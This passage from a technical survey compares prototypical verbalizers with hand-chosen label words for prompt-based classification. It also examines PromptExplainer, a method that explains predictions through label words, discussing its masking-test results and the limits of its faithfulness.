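| Prototypical | 64.2 | 84.5 | 36.1 | 64.4 |

With one example per class, prototypes scored well above the other two automatic methods and well below hand-chosen words. With 16, they matched hand-chosen words on AG News and beat them on Yahoo. The lead on Yahoo is doubtful because the score for hand-chosen words fell from 64.1% with eight examples to 58.8% with 16, which suggests unstable training.

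With no labelled examples, hand-chosen words scored 75.1% on AG News and 43.1% on Yahoo. The prototypical verbalizer scored lower on both datasets with one labelled example per class and higher on both with two. Readable class names therefore helped roughly as much as one to two labelled examples per class on these tasks.

Nobody can read a prototype as a word, but a person could look at the training texts closest to it, which would explain the class by examples instead of by a name.

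### Explaining predictions with label words

If label words keep their meaning inside the model, they might help to explain its predictions. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExplainer*, use them to estimate how much each word of the input supports each class. A masked model normally applies its word-predicting layer only at the blank. PromptExplainer applies it at every position, looks up the scores of the label words there, and turns them into probabilities:

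$$E_i(y) = \frac{e^{s_i(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_i(y')}}$$

Here s_i(y) is the score of class y's label words at position i. At most positions the most probable word is the one already there, but related words also get some probability. In a text that calls Ivan Parker an "American Southern Gospel singer", the label words for the class "artist" score relatively high at the position of "singer", so the method highlights that word.

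The researchers tested the explanations by hiding parts of the input. In one test they hid every token, then restored them in order of importance, averaging the probability of the correct class along the way. A good explanation ranks the decisive words first, which gives a high average. The label words came from the verbalizer in *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*. PromptExplainer scored 76.5% on AG News, compared with 72.6% for the best of five established methods. It also led on the other three datasets, though only by 0.2 points on film reviews.

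The researchers repeated the test on AG News with other verbalizers.

| Verbalizer | PromptExplainer (%) | Best other method (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-chosen, 1 word per class | 69.6 | 70.7 |
| Hand-chosen, 10 words | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Hand-chosen, 30 words | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| Prototypical | 70.7 | 69.1 |

Feng and colleagues say that PromptExplainer improves as the number of label words grows, but its score fell by 11 points between 10 words and 30. The other methods' scores fell too, so the drop probably comes from a less confident classifier. As label words were added, PromptExplainer went from 1.1 points behind the best of the other methods to 1.7 and then 2.3 points ahead.

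The last row matters more for readability. PromptExplainer also led with prototypes, which aren't words, so its success in this test doesn't depend on label words, readable or not. The highlighted input is readable in any case, because a person wrote it. Readable label words add a reason for the highlighting, such as that "singer" is close to "artist". With "Nil" and "unknown" as label words, the method would still highlight parts of the input, but nobody could say why those parts belonged to either class.

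That reason may also be wrong. The classifier's decision comes from the blank, while PromptExplainer reads the other positions, so it could highlight a word that resembles a label word but didn't influence the blank. The paper's printed examples can't reveal this error because they test plausibility, meaning whether each method highlights the words a person would choose. The hiding test is better evidence, but a word that resembles the class name will usually raise the class's probability when it reappears, whether or not the model relied on it in the full text.

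Swapping the label words would test PromptExplainer more strictly. A model tuned to fill the blank with "terrible" for favourable reviews and "great" for unfavourable ones may still rank "great" above "terrible" at the position of "wonderful". PromptExplainer would then present "wonderful" as evidence of an unfavourable review, even though the model had correctly treated it as praise.
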